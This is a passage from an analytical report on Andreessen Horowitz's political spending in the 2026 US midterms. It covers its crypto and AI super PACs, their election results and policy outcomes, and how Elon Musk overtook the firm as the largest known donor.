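| Ohio Senate, general election | $64 million from crypto for Husted and against Brown | Brown won |
| Alabama Senate, Republican primary | $13.7 million from crypto and AI for Moore | Moore won |
| Nebraska Senate, general election | $13.5 million from Fairshake against Osborn | Osborn lost |
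| Illinois Senate, Democratic primary | $10.4 million from Fairshake against Stratton | Stratton won |
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | just over $8 million from Leading the Future against Bores | Bores lost |
| Kentucky Senate, Republican primary | nearly $8 million from crypto for Barr | Barr won |
| Texas's 18th District, Democratic primary contest | $6.4 million from crypto for Menefee and against Green | Menefee won |
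| South Carolina Senate, runoff and general election | $4.8 million from AI for Graham | Graham lost in November |
| Wisconsin's 1st District, general election | $1.9 million from crypto for Steil | Steil lost |

Leading the Future also lost some races where it spent less. American Mission spent $590,428 supporting Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana, who conceded. It also spent $509,000 helping Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary in North Carolina, but a group that wants stronger AI regulation then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost in November. In Florida, Think Big spent about $260,000 supporting the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won although Public First's Republican arm spent more than three times as much on his opponent.

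Some of the crypto and AI industries' widely reported defeats had little to do with a16z. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But that count covers both industries' super PACs, including Public First. In Iowa and Texas, the crypto money came from the Winklevosses' Digital Freedom Fund and Fellowship PAC, not from Fairshake.

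The losses also don't prove that voters were punishing crypto or AI, because some of Fairshake's candidates would probably have lost whoever paid for their ads. It was a good year for Democrats, and Fairshake's money heavily favored Republicans. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that the network spent about $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats, and another $36 million opposing Democratic candidates, partly in primaries.

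The evidence for a backlash is better on AI, though still mixed. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. In one poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living, and that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear.

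### Win rates and the committees' own account

Fairshake described the year as a success. A spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that the group had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) quotes another statement, by the spokesman Geoff Vetter, that the group was "proud to have helped Sen. Ricketts weather the waves of a hard-fought cycle."

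White doesn't dispute that Fairshake won most of its races, but her breakdown makes its win rate much less impressive. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56 percent). A committee can raise its overall win rate by buying small amounts of advertising for more candidates who are going to win anyway.

By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters, and only Jackson had lost. This record is also weak evidence of the group's power, because it doesn't show how many of the candidates needed help.

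The committees' success rate is lower when measured in dollars instead of races. White's *Election results* reports that the crypto and AI super PACs achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of their primary money was spent on the winning side. For Fairshake, about half the money spent over the whole election was on the winning side. Dollars are the better measure of whether the largest expenditures succeeded, but they can also mislead, because committees spend most where the outcome is in doubt.

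Neither measure captures everything the money may have bought. Members with safe seats still vote on crypto and AI bills, and they may remember who advertised for them. The threat of an expensive campaign can also change what a candidate says. During Brown's comeback, strategists told Reuters that he had become quiet and even conciliatory on crypto, and his campaign manager said Brown recognized that crypto "is part of America's economy." Fairshake's network still spent tens of millions of dollars trying to beat him, but he returned to the Senate.

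## What did the firm want, and did it get it?

Andreessen Horowitz wanted clear federal rules for crypto, one national AI standard instead of differing state laws, and policies that help startups. It got friendlier regulators and a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens that aim to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. But by December 2026 Congress had not passed the larger crypto bill or overridden any state AI law. Most of the firm's gains came from the Trump administration, which agreed with it on crypto and AI, so it is hard to tell how much the donations helped.

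| Aim or gain | Latest status |
|---|---|
| An end to the federal case against Coinbase | dropped in February 2025 |
| A stablecoin law (the GENIUS Act) | signed in July 2025 |
| A law on crypto markets (the CLARITY Act) | failed a Senate vote on September 15, 2026, and still pending in late October |
| One national AI standard | an executive order in December 2025, but no law |
| No separate state rules for AI developers | California's in force, New York's and Illinois's due in January 2027 |
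| A seat for Andreessen on the president's science council | appointed in March 2026 |
| Former partners in government | one due to leave the White House in June 2026, one running the federal personnel office in September 2025 |

### How the giving grew

The firm announced its move into politics in December 2023. In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) called its leaders "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would support candidates with an optimistic view of technology and oppose those who wanted to "choke off important technologies." He wrote that the firm was getting involved "for the first time," although it had given Fairshake $5 million that October and another $14 million the day before his post.

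The Times put the 2024-cycle donations at about $63 million, according to Coinlive. About $47 million of that went to Fairshake and its associated PACs, as Fortune (2024) reported that May. The Revolving Door Project lists another $4.5 million from Andreessen to Right for America, a pro-Trump super PAC, and $844,600 to a joint fund for Trump's campaign and Republican party committees. That leaves roughly $11 million for Horowitz's personal gifts and all other donations.

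Other counts are higher. Astral Codex Ten credits Andreessen with $40 million to $50 million and Horowitz with $40 million, or $80 million to $90 million together. The main reason for the difference is probably the firm's post-election payment to Fairshake, which would bring the Times's figure to $86.5 million. The blog describes the money as personal, although most of it came from the firm.

The firm's donations had nearly doubled by May 2026, almost entirely because of AI. It gave the crypto committees about $47 million in each cycle, and its gifts to Leading the Future nearly equal the $52.5 million increase.

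### What the firm asked for

The founders set out their politics most fully in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), where they called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, or "Little Tech." They argued that large companies use their influence in Washington to get rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and that startups lose because they "do not show up" there.

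They accused regulators of using investigations and threats against blockchain companies, pressing banks to drop startups as customers, and stopping large companies from buying small ones. They also opposed a proposed tax on unrealized gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner hasn't sold. Such a tax would hit venture capitalists hard, since much of their wealth is in stakes they can't easily sell. They wanted more nuclear power, more skilled immigration and more defense contracts for new companies.

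The founders promised to judge politicians on these issues "regardless of party." Less than two weeks later, Chapman and Allison reported that both men planned to donate to groups supporting Trump. That plan was consistent with the promise, because a single-issue donor can easily end up giving mostly to one party. But Trump didn't follow their whole agenda. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

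On crypto, Horowitz wanted clear rules that would remove "bad actors" and let the rest of the industry grow. On AI, he wanted existing laws to apply to the technology without "regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D." FLOPs are arithmetic operations, and whether some AI laws cover a model depends on how many were used to train it.

a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* turns that position into a plan with nine parts. The most important part divides the work between Congress and the states. Congress would regulate how companies develop models, and states would punish harmful uses. A state could prosecute someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, for example, but it couldn't write its own rules for building the chatbot. States would also keep their powers over consumer protection, civil rights and children's safety.

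The firm's main argument for this division is the cost to startups of complying with state laws. A startup that has to change its product for a new state law must take engineers away from building it, and the firm warned in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* that a patchwork of such laws could "cripple Little Tech." A large company can spread the same compliance cost over far more customers.

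That argument is reasonable against some laws but weaker against those that Leading the Future has fought hardest. New York's RAISE Act requires safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Few startups earn that much. The firm also has a stake in OpenAI, so a lighter national standard would help some large companies in its portfolio.

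The argument is stronger for Colorado's law, which also covers businesses that use AI tools. Proskauer, a law firm, warned that this law would matter to companies that had been able to ignore most state AI rules.

The firm's proposed national standard would also require less of developers than New York does. Its model label would list the developer, the release date, the period the training data covers, the intended uses, the languages and the terms of service, but not how the developer had tested for dangerous abilities. The plan would exempt less powerful models from the label. It does suggest that a federal office test models for risks such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control.

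### Crypto: friendlier regulators and half the legislation

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Coinbase in June 2023 for running an unregistered exchange. Coinbase replied that the tokens on its platform weren't securities and that the SEC had never given it a workable way to register. In February 2025, a month after Trump took office, the SEC dropped the case without a fine and gave up the right to bring the same claims again. The agency said it wanted to write new policy and wasn't judging the merits. The outcome helped a16z, which has a stake in Coinbase.

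The change of president is the simplest explanation. Trump had promised crypto supporters that he would replace the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, and Gensler left on inauguration day. Fairshake had stayed out of the presidential race, so the firm's largest gifts weren't spent on electing Trump. Andreessen's roughly $5.3 million in gifts for Trump may have made Trump more willing to listen to him, but they were a small part of what Trump's side raised. Trump's family had also entered the crypto business in 2024, so he had his own reasons to want friendlier regulators.

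Congress passed the GENIUS Act in the summer of 2025. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called its treatment of stablecoins a "light-touch approach," according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The CLARITY Act also began well, passing the House that July by 294 votes to 134, with 78 Democrats in favor, according to Coin360 (2026).

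The crypto industry itself then helped stall the CLARITY Act in the Senate. In January 2026 major companies withdrew their support, and one said publicly that a flawed bill would be worse than none. Baker McKenzie's *The Clarity Act Delay and What It Reveals About U.S. Crypto Regulation* (2026) treats the withdrawal as evidence of the industry's power. The withdrawal also shows that Fairshake's donors couldn't dictate the bill's terms, since no company would have needed to withdraw if they could.

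Later that month, Fortune (2026) doubted that Fairshake's $193 million would be enough to get the stalled bill passed. Democrats wanted to bar senior officials, including the president, from profiting from crypto, but an amendment to add an ethics provision failed along party lines. The Senate Banking Committee approved the bill 15–9 in May. Steptoe's *Clarity Delayed* describes how the bill then stalled for months while senators argued about the ethics rules and rewards on crypto deposits. The crypto companies also faced opposition from another wealthy industry, as banking groups pressed for changes to the rewards provisions.

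On September 15 the Senate voted 49–50 on taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. No Democrat voted in favor, not even Elissa Slotkin, although Fairshake's network had spent more than $10 million supporting her 2024 campaign in Michigan. If donations reliably bought votes, hers should have been one of the easiest to get.

The bill was still formally pending on October 22, after the vote, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). The article also reported that Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, blamed Democrats for rejecting protections for customers' funds. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

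Regulators may still give the industry some of what it wanted. *Cloture Filed on CLARITY Act Motion to Proceed* (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the agency for commodity markets, planned to write crypto rules whether or not the bill passed. But such rules are easier to reverse than a law, so a less friendly president could undo them.

### AI: an executive order but no national law

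The campaign for federal preemption had already failed once when Leading the Future launched. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The next month Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, presented the new super PAC as a way to support politicians who understand AI. In a post that Fortune quotes, he wrote that without the right policies, "we risk ceding the future of AI."

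Trump then tried to override the states without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But an executive order can't repeal a state law.

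The administration's later steps had the same weakness. In March 2026 it published a framework for Congress to follow, but the framework "does not change the law," according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules can implicitly override a law like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

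Critics give a16z a lot of credit for the order. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Johnston (2026) says the firm "successfully pushed" for it. The firm didn't respond to his request for comment. Its regular contact with White House officials makes the claim plausible.

The donations are a less convincing explanation for Trump's order. The firm's largest AI gifts went to a super PAC for congressional races, and MAGA Inc. had received only a few million dollars from the firm's side when Trump signed the order. In July 2025, a month before the firm's first payment to Leading the Future, the White House had also published an AI plan that opposed heavy state regulation. Trump and his advisers seem to have shared the firm's view already, though the firm may have helped turn that view into an order.

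Colorado came closest to giving the industry what it wanted. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. The privacy center said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits probably added pressure, though legislators had amended the law before. Colorado still plans to regulate AI, and its attorney general proposed rules for the new law in August.

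Elsewhere, states kept regulating the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois added a law in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to pay for annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). a16z wanted states to leave such rules for model developers to Congress.

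In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft national framework called the Great American AI Act. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that any such law will need votes from both parties. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrow its override of state laws.

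The two representatives' later FRONTIER Act is closer to what Bullock wanted. It would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would not affect general laws or protections for minors. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption," under which a state could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. That would defeat much of the firm's purpose, because developers could still face different rules in New York and California. Trahan's version is more likely to be the starting point because Democrats take control of the House in January.

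AI itself has also changed the politics. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, when the model's hacking abilities led Trump officials to take national security risks more seriously. That shift, which no donor paid for, moved the administration away from the position the firm had been supporting.

### Seats and government jobs

In March 2026 Trump appointed Andreessen to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists him among 13 appointees, with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Fred Ehrsam, a co-founder of Coinbase. The members are outside volunteers who advise but can't make rules. According to Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026), almost all of them had run major technology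 companies.

Andreessen had given $443,000 to the Republican National Committee 12 days before the announcement. The timing looks bad, but he would have been an obvious choice without that gift, because he had supported Trump since 2024 and had helped his team with policy after the election, as Fortune (2024) reported. It is harder to say whether he would have become so close to Trump without giving him any money.

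The former partners' jobs raise a similar problem. Fortune's *The cast of tech characters who will be key* (2025) called the new administration "the Andreessen Horowitz White House in some ways" after Trump chose Sriram Krishnan as an AI adviser and Scott Kupor to head the Office of Personnel Management. In *The Tech People Helping the Trump Administration Shake Up Government*, Black later counted at least four current or former partners, including Andreessen, in formal or informal roles.

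Krishnan's job mattered more to the firm's policy aims than Kupor's. Krishnan helped broker early-access deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI before announcing that he would leave at the end of June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. He planned to start an institution to keep influencing AI policy from outside government. Kupor's office manages the federal workforce and has little to do with crypto or AI rules. *He left Andreessen Horowitz to help Trump downsize the government* (Mathews, 2025) profiled Kupor in September 2025 as he tried to eliminate nearly 300,000 federal jobs.

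Donations could have helped these people get their jobs, but Andreessen's advice on whom to hire and Krishnan's friendship with Musk could have helped too. Having an ally in government also doesn't guarantee results, as Krishnan served for more than a year without getting preemption through Congress.

### The critics and the firm's answer

One of the sharpest attacks came from John O'Farrell, the first general partner that Andreessen and Horowitz hired, in 2010, who resigned in May 2025. About two weeks before the Manhattan primary, he published *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* in the New York Times (O'Farrell, 2026). He argued that Leading the Future was raising money to frighten politicians away from AI regulation, not to win the debate about it.

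O'Farrell's main evidence was the campaign against Alex Bores. Its ads barely mentioned AI, but he thought other legislators would still understand the threat. He also opposed Public First's spending in support of Bores, because he considered huge political spending "toxic to our democracy" whichever side it helped.

O'Farrell isn't hostile to the industry, since he still holds investments in the firm's funds, including large positions in AI and crypto, and accepts that bad regulation could cripple a useful technology. He wanted the companies to spend the money on teaching officials about AI, on public services, or on trying to show that AI can find a cure for cancer. He also disclosed that he might pay for efforts to expose the AI lobby, which gave him some stake in the political fight.

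He predicted that the spending would fail because it was based on a misreading of the public mood. The year's results partly support his prediction, although Bores lost his primary.

The Campaign Legal Center argues more broadly that AI companies and investors first gave money to win over the Trump administration, saw clear "returns" in policy, and then turned to Congress. It says their spending drowns out ordinary voters, and cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. It wants stronger disclosure, stricter rules on coordination between super PACs and campaigns, and eventually an end to unlimited corporate and individual spending on elections.

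The center's claims about the scale of the money and the donors' interest in the outcome are well supported. Its claim about "returns" is harder to support, because an administration that already wanted less regulation would have adopted many of the same policies without the donations. The order of events is also a little different for Andreessen, since he decided to support Trump months before the 2024 election.

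Johnston's criticism is more about motive. He surveys 18 of the firm's investments, including $1 million in Doublespeed, which runs thousands of fake social media accounts for advertisers. He argues that companies like this benefit from weak rules, and that the firm therefore does too.

a16z's roadmap has a general answer to that kind of charge. The firm says its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it would be hurt by a market full of unsafe or misleading products. It also says fraud and discrimination laws should apply in full when someone uses AI to break them. Those laws would cover some of the conduct Johnston describes, although he would presumably reply that the firm invested in Doublespeed anyway.

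The founders defend the donations by arguing that large companies were already well represented in Washington and startups were not. Even some critics accept part of the grievance. Astral Codex Ten, which opposes Leading the Future, calls the Biden administration's treatment of crypto "arbitrary and punitive." But a legitimate complaint about regulators doesn't settle O'Farrell's objection to using attack ads on unrelated subjects to avoid a debate.

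### Do donations change policy?

Researchers have found little evidence that donations change how members of Congress vote. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of the question. In roughly three-quarters of the results, contributions had no significant effect or seemed to move votes against what the donors wanted. A legislator's party, beliefs and voters mattered far more. Donors tend to give to people who already agree with them, so a simple comparison of donations and votes overstates the money's effect.

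In *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch looked instead for benefits to companies. They compared cases where a company's favored candidate narrowly won with cases where the candidate narrowly lost. Since luck decides many very close elections, the two groups should otherwise be similar. The wins didn't noticeably raise the companies' share prices, which suggests that investors didn't expect valuable favors.

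The evidence that donors get more access is stronger. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet members who had donated to campaigns. The group told a randomly chosen subset of the offices that these people were donors, and senior officials in those offices were three to four times as likely to make themselves available. A meeting can let a donor shape the details of a bill that few other people are following, even if it doesn't win a vote.

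Both findings fit what happened to a16z. It had no trouble reaching officials, yet it couldn't get 60 senators to take up the CLARITY Act. But most of this research is about gifts within the legal contribution limits, and a super PAC, unlike those donors, can threaten a politician with a $10 million campaign.

Astral Codex Ten argues that this threat made the crypto money so effective in 2024. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat who had criticized the industry, and she came third in her Senate primary. She might well have lost anyway, but other politicians still had reason to notice. A committee's bank balance can also frighten people before it buys any ads, and by the day before the 2024 presidential election Fairshake had already announced a $78 million fund for the midterms, CoinDesk reported.

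The blog concluded in 2025 that Andreessen's approach had "basically worked" and would probably work again. That prediction looks too confident after Fairshake's defeat in Ohio and the failed Senate vote. The threat could still have had effects that are hard to measure, because a legislator who quietly decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no vote to study. But it didn't stop Illinois, which passed its AI law almost a year after Leading the Future announced itself and several months after the group began attacking Bores.

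## Did Andreessen Horowitz remain the largest donor?

No, Elon Musk overtook a16z by the end of September 2026, and the firm was probably fourth by mid-October. Musk gave about $486 million in the midterms, more than four times a16z's total. The firm and its founders were still first in a list the Times published on August 28, but their total had stopped growing, and Musk gave at least $276 million between July and September.

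| Donor | May | August 28 | Mid-October | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a16z and its founders | over $115 million | $115.3 million | over $113 million | – |
| Elon Musk | $85 million | $90.5 million | $445.6 million | $486 million |
| Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein | not in the top four | $70 million | $150 million | – |
| Jeff Yass | $81.8 million | $93.8 million | $110.4 million | – |
| George Soros (with his son Alex from August) | $102.9 million | $103.7 million | $103.4 million | – |

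The May, August and October figures come from the Times, except for a16z's October figure, which comes from the news agency AFP. Bloomberg calculated Musk's December total after committees filed their post-election reports. Those reports may have added to other donors' totals too, but a16z would have needed about $370 million in late gifts to catch up with Musk.

### Still first in August

In the August list, which RecentlyHeard republished, a16z led the Soroses by $11.6 million. Below them, Yass had moved ahead of Musk since May by adding $12 million, while Musk added only $5.5 million. Neither appeared to be gaining fast enough to threaten a16z's lead.

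But the Times also reported that Musk had authorized his super PAC to spend at least $100 million more to help Republicans. Less than $25 million of that would have moved him past a16z into first place.

Musk may already have been the largest donor when the list came out. Super PACs that file quarterly had reported gifts only through June 30, and monthly filers only through July, so the list could have missed a large check from him in July or August.

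The August figures are a better check on the May article because by then every federal committee had reported its donors at least through June. None of a16z's three rivals had passed it. The Times was right in May that a16z led the donors whose gifts were traceable, and the filing delay had not concealed a larger donor among those three.

### What Musk gave over the summer

The public learned on October 12, three days before the quarterly filing deadline, that Musk had become the largest known donor. The Times reported his new gifts first, and Andrew Romeo, a spokesman for his super PAC, confirmed the numbers, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026). Musk had given $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, $76 million to his own America PAC, and $10 million to Lone Star Liberty PAC, which supported Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee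 for Senate in Texas.

The money Musk gave the Senate Leadership Fund in September was by itself about $43 million more than everything a16z and its founders had given since the 2024 election.

Like Musk, the Uihleins, who own the shipping supply company Uline, passed a16z that quarter. Political Wire's *Three Megadonors Are Powering the GOP Spending Edge* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Richard Uihlein put another $66 million into one super PAC, which brought his total past $130 million. Yass gave another $10 million to the committee backing Vivek Ramaswamy for governor of Ohio.

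One Nation, the Senate Leadership Fund's dark-money nonprofit, probably passed a16z at about the same time. It had given $75.7 million as of the August list and almost $138 million by October 21.

### Where a16z ranked in October

*Tech titans, crypto moguls dominate US midterm money race*, published by Hürriyet Daily News, gives AFP's ranking of the 15 largest donors, which groups business partners and married couples as the Times did. a16z's founders came fourth, with over $113 million, after Musk, One Nation and the Uihleins. Yass was close behind with $109 million.

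AFP's breakdown of the donations is nearly the same as the one from May. Its Fairshake figure, $46.8 million, is $700,000 lower than May's. AFP may have left out the firm's probable gifts to Fairshake's affiliates, which would explain most of the difference. Nothing in the breakdown suggests a large new gift after the spring.

The Times's autumn list covers donations through October 14. Zdun and Schleifer (2026), in *¿Cuáles son los mayores donantes de la campaña de las midterms 2026?*, put Musk at $445.6 million and the Uihleins at $150 million. If a16z's total was still about $115 million, it would have been fourth on that list too, behind One Nation and ahead of Yass. The main uncertainty is Majority Forward, a Democratic nonprofit that had given $104 million in AFP's count and could have passed a16z by giving about $11 million more.

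The two October counts of Musk's donations differ by about $80 million, even though they use similar rules. Timing probably explains most of the difference. AFP's count is dated October 21, the day before pre-election reports covering the first two weeks of October were due. Musk seems to have given America PAC nearly as much in those two weeks as in the previous three months.

The founders rank lower when donors are counted individually. MarketWatch's *These 10 megadonors have spent a total of $1 billion* (2026) uses OpenSecrets data on gifts to super PACs and other outside groups. Andreessen and Horowitz tie for sixth with $55.78 million each, behind Musk, Richard Uihlein, Yass, Michael Bloomberg and the Republican donor Miriam Adelson. Their combined $111.6 million would rank third, just ahead of Yass.

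Those identical totals also suggest who gave the $3 million to MAGA Inc. that no tracker attributed to anyone. Andreessen gave $3 million of his own to that committee, so Horowitz must have given a similar amount to some outside group for their totals to match, and MAGA Inc. is the obvious candidate.

By then, a16z trailed the largest donor by more than $300 million, a gap that no starting date for the count could close. The date still affected a16z's rank, though. AFP counted from November 6, 2024, the day Fairshake received the firm's post-election payment. If AFP had started a day later, a16z's total would have been about $90 million, and it would have dropped from fourth to around eighth, assuming the other totals stayed the same.

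### Why the lead disappeared

a16z gave early and Musk gave late. The firm's four largest gifts arrived between November 2024 and February 2026, while about four-fifths of Musk's final total came after the filings behind the August list. Soros also gave early, and his total barely moved between May and October.

An industry committee has good reasons to want its money early. A large bank balance can be a threat even before it is spent, and Congress was already debating crypto and AI rules in 2025. By the summer of 2026, neither of the firm's main committees was short of cash. Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent, so it would have had little use for another large check from a16z.

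Money is often more useful to a party late in a campaign, when strategists know which seats are close. In 2026, Michael Beckel of Issue One, which campaigns for changes to election funding, told MarketWatch that many seats looked much more competitive than they had a few months earlier. Republicans were defending their majorities in both chambers under an unpopular president, and Romeo said Musk's money would give them "a fighting chance to defy history."

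Musk described the stakes similarly in a post quoted by MarketWatch. He said his biggest concern was that Democrats would win the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2028, then make their majority permanent, partly by admitting new states. He wanted enough Republican senators in 2029 to prevent that. This fear would give him a reason to donate more as his party's position gets worse, so his final total is hard to predict from what he has given by May.

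The disclosure rules made the change look more sudden than it was. Musk gave the money over three months, but most of it became public in one week. His last gifts weren't disclosed until a month after the vote, because super PACs, unlike candidates' campaigns, don't have to report large last-minute donations within 48 hours.

### How much did Musk give in the end?

Published totals for Musk run from $365 million to $515 million, mostly because they cover different dates and different kinds of committee.

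| Count | Musk's total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AFP, October 21 | over $365 million | federal reports available before the pre-election filings |
| The Times's autumn list | $445.6 million | federal committees, through October 14 |
| The Times, November 2 | $474 million | disclosed gifts to federal and state groups since January 2025 |
| Bloomberg, December 3 | $486 million | candidates and committees, including the last days of the campaign |
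| CNBC, December 4 | $515 million | evidently the Times's $474 million plus the last gifts |

The two Times figures differ because the larger one includes money for state politics and other groups that don't report to the FEC. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I’ve done enough’*, explains that the larger count also used state records and filings with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). About $16 million went to state efforts in Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. The remaining $12 million or so of the difference may have gone to groups that report to the IRS.

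Musk's final total depends on which of those two totals one starts from. The December filings showed another $40.9 million from him, with $37.8 million going to America PAC and $3.1 million given as goods or services, according to 14ymedio's *Elon Musk donó más de 500 millones de dólares en las elecciones* (2026). Adding that to $445.6 million gives Bloomberg's total, which Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) quotes, while adding it to $474 million gives CNBC's total.

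Bloomberg's figure for Musk is the better one to compare with a16z's, because the Times's counts of the firm's donations leave out state committees that don't register with the FEC. But Bloomberg's figure may need correcting, because America PAC refunded Musk $20.3 million after the election. Subtracting that would lower his total to about $466 million.

The true amount could also be higher. Stanciuc notes that Musk made dark-money donations during the cycle, which none of these totals can fully include.

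Grouping also affects Musk's total much more than it did in May. Cameron reports that the FEC listed slightly over $110 million in Musk's own name by mid-October. The rest came through other entities, including the Elon Musk Revocable Trust and United States of America Inc., a nonprofit he controls. Counting only the donations in his own name, Musk would have fallen just short of the combined total for a16z and its founders, but that comparison would exclude his entities while grouping a16z with its founders.

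All of these totals are records. According to Stanciuc, only Michael Bloomberg, who paid for his own presidential campaign in 2020, had spent more than $474 million in one cycle. Musk had given about $290 million in 2024.

### The election result

Democrats won both the House and the Senate, although most of the largest donors' money favored Republicans. *Tracking the money* (2026), an Al Jazeera analysis republished by Dominican Republic Post, found that the 50 largest donors had given $2.77 billion by late October. About 60 percent came from donors aligned with Republicans, 30 percent from donors aligned with Democrats, and 10 percent from bipartisan or special-interest donors, including crypto groups.

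Musk spent the most on Paxton, about $212 million by the Times's count, but Paxton lost the Texas Senate race to James Talarico. Mesa (2026) notes in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* that no Democrat had won a Senate race in Texas since 1988. Yass's main candidate, Ramaswamy, lost the Ohio governor's race by about seven points.

Musk's overall record was better. *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026) cites a BBC count in which 44 of the 106 candidates he backed lost, so more than half won. As with Fairshake's win rate, that doesn't show how many of the winners needed his help.

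After the vote, Musk said he felt "pretty foolish" about spending so much for so little, but added that the result might have been much worse without his money. He could be right, since losing a race doesn't prove the money had no effect.

The lists of top donors also exaggerate how far Republicans could outspend Democrats in a given race. Beckel pointed out that Democratic candidates had raised more than their opponents in many places, and that Republican super PACs were partly closing that gap. A candidate's dollar buys more television time than a super PAC's, because federal law entitles campaigns to a station's lowest rate in the weeks before an election, while super PACs have to pay the market price.

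The Republican share also depends on how donors are labeled. Zdun and Schleifer classified 71 percent of the top 20 donors' money as Republican, including Andreessen and Horowitz's. In the OpenSecrets data, only 12.4 percent of each founder's money went to Republican or right-leaning groups, and 0.1 percent went to Democratic or left-leaning ones. Reclassifying a16z's roughly $115 million as non-Republican would lower the Republican share to about 65 percent, still a large majority.
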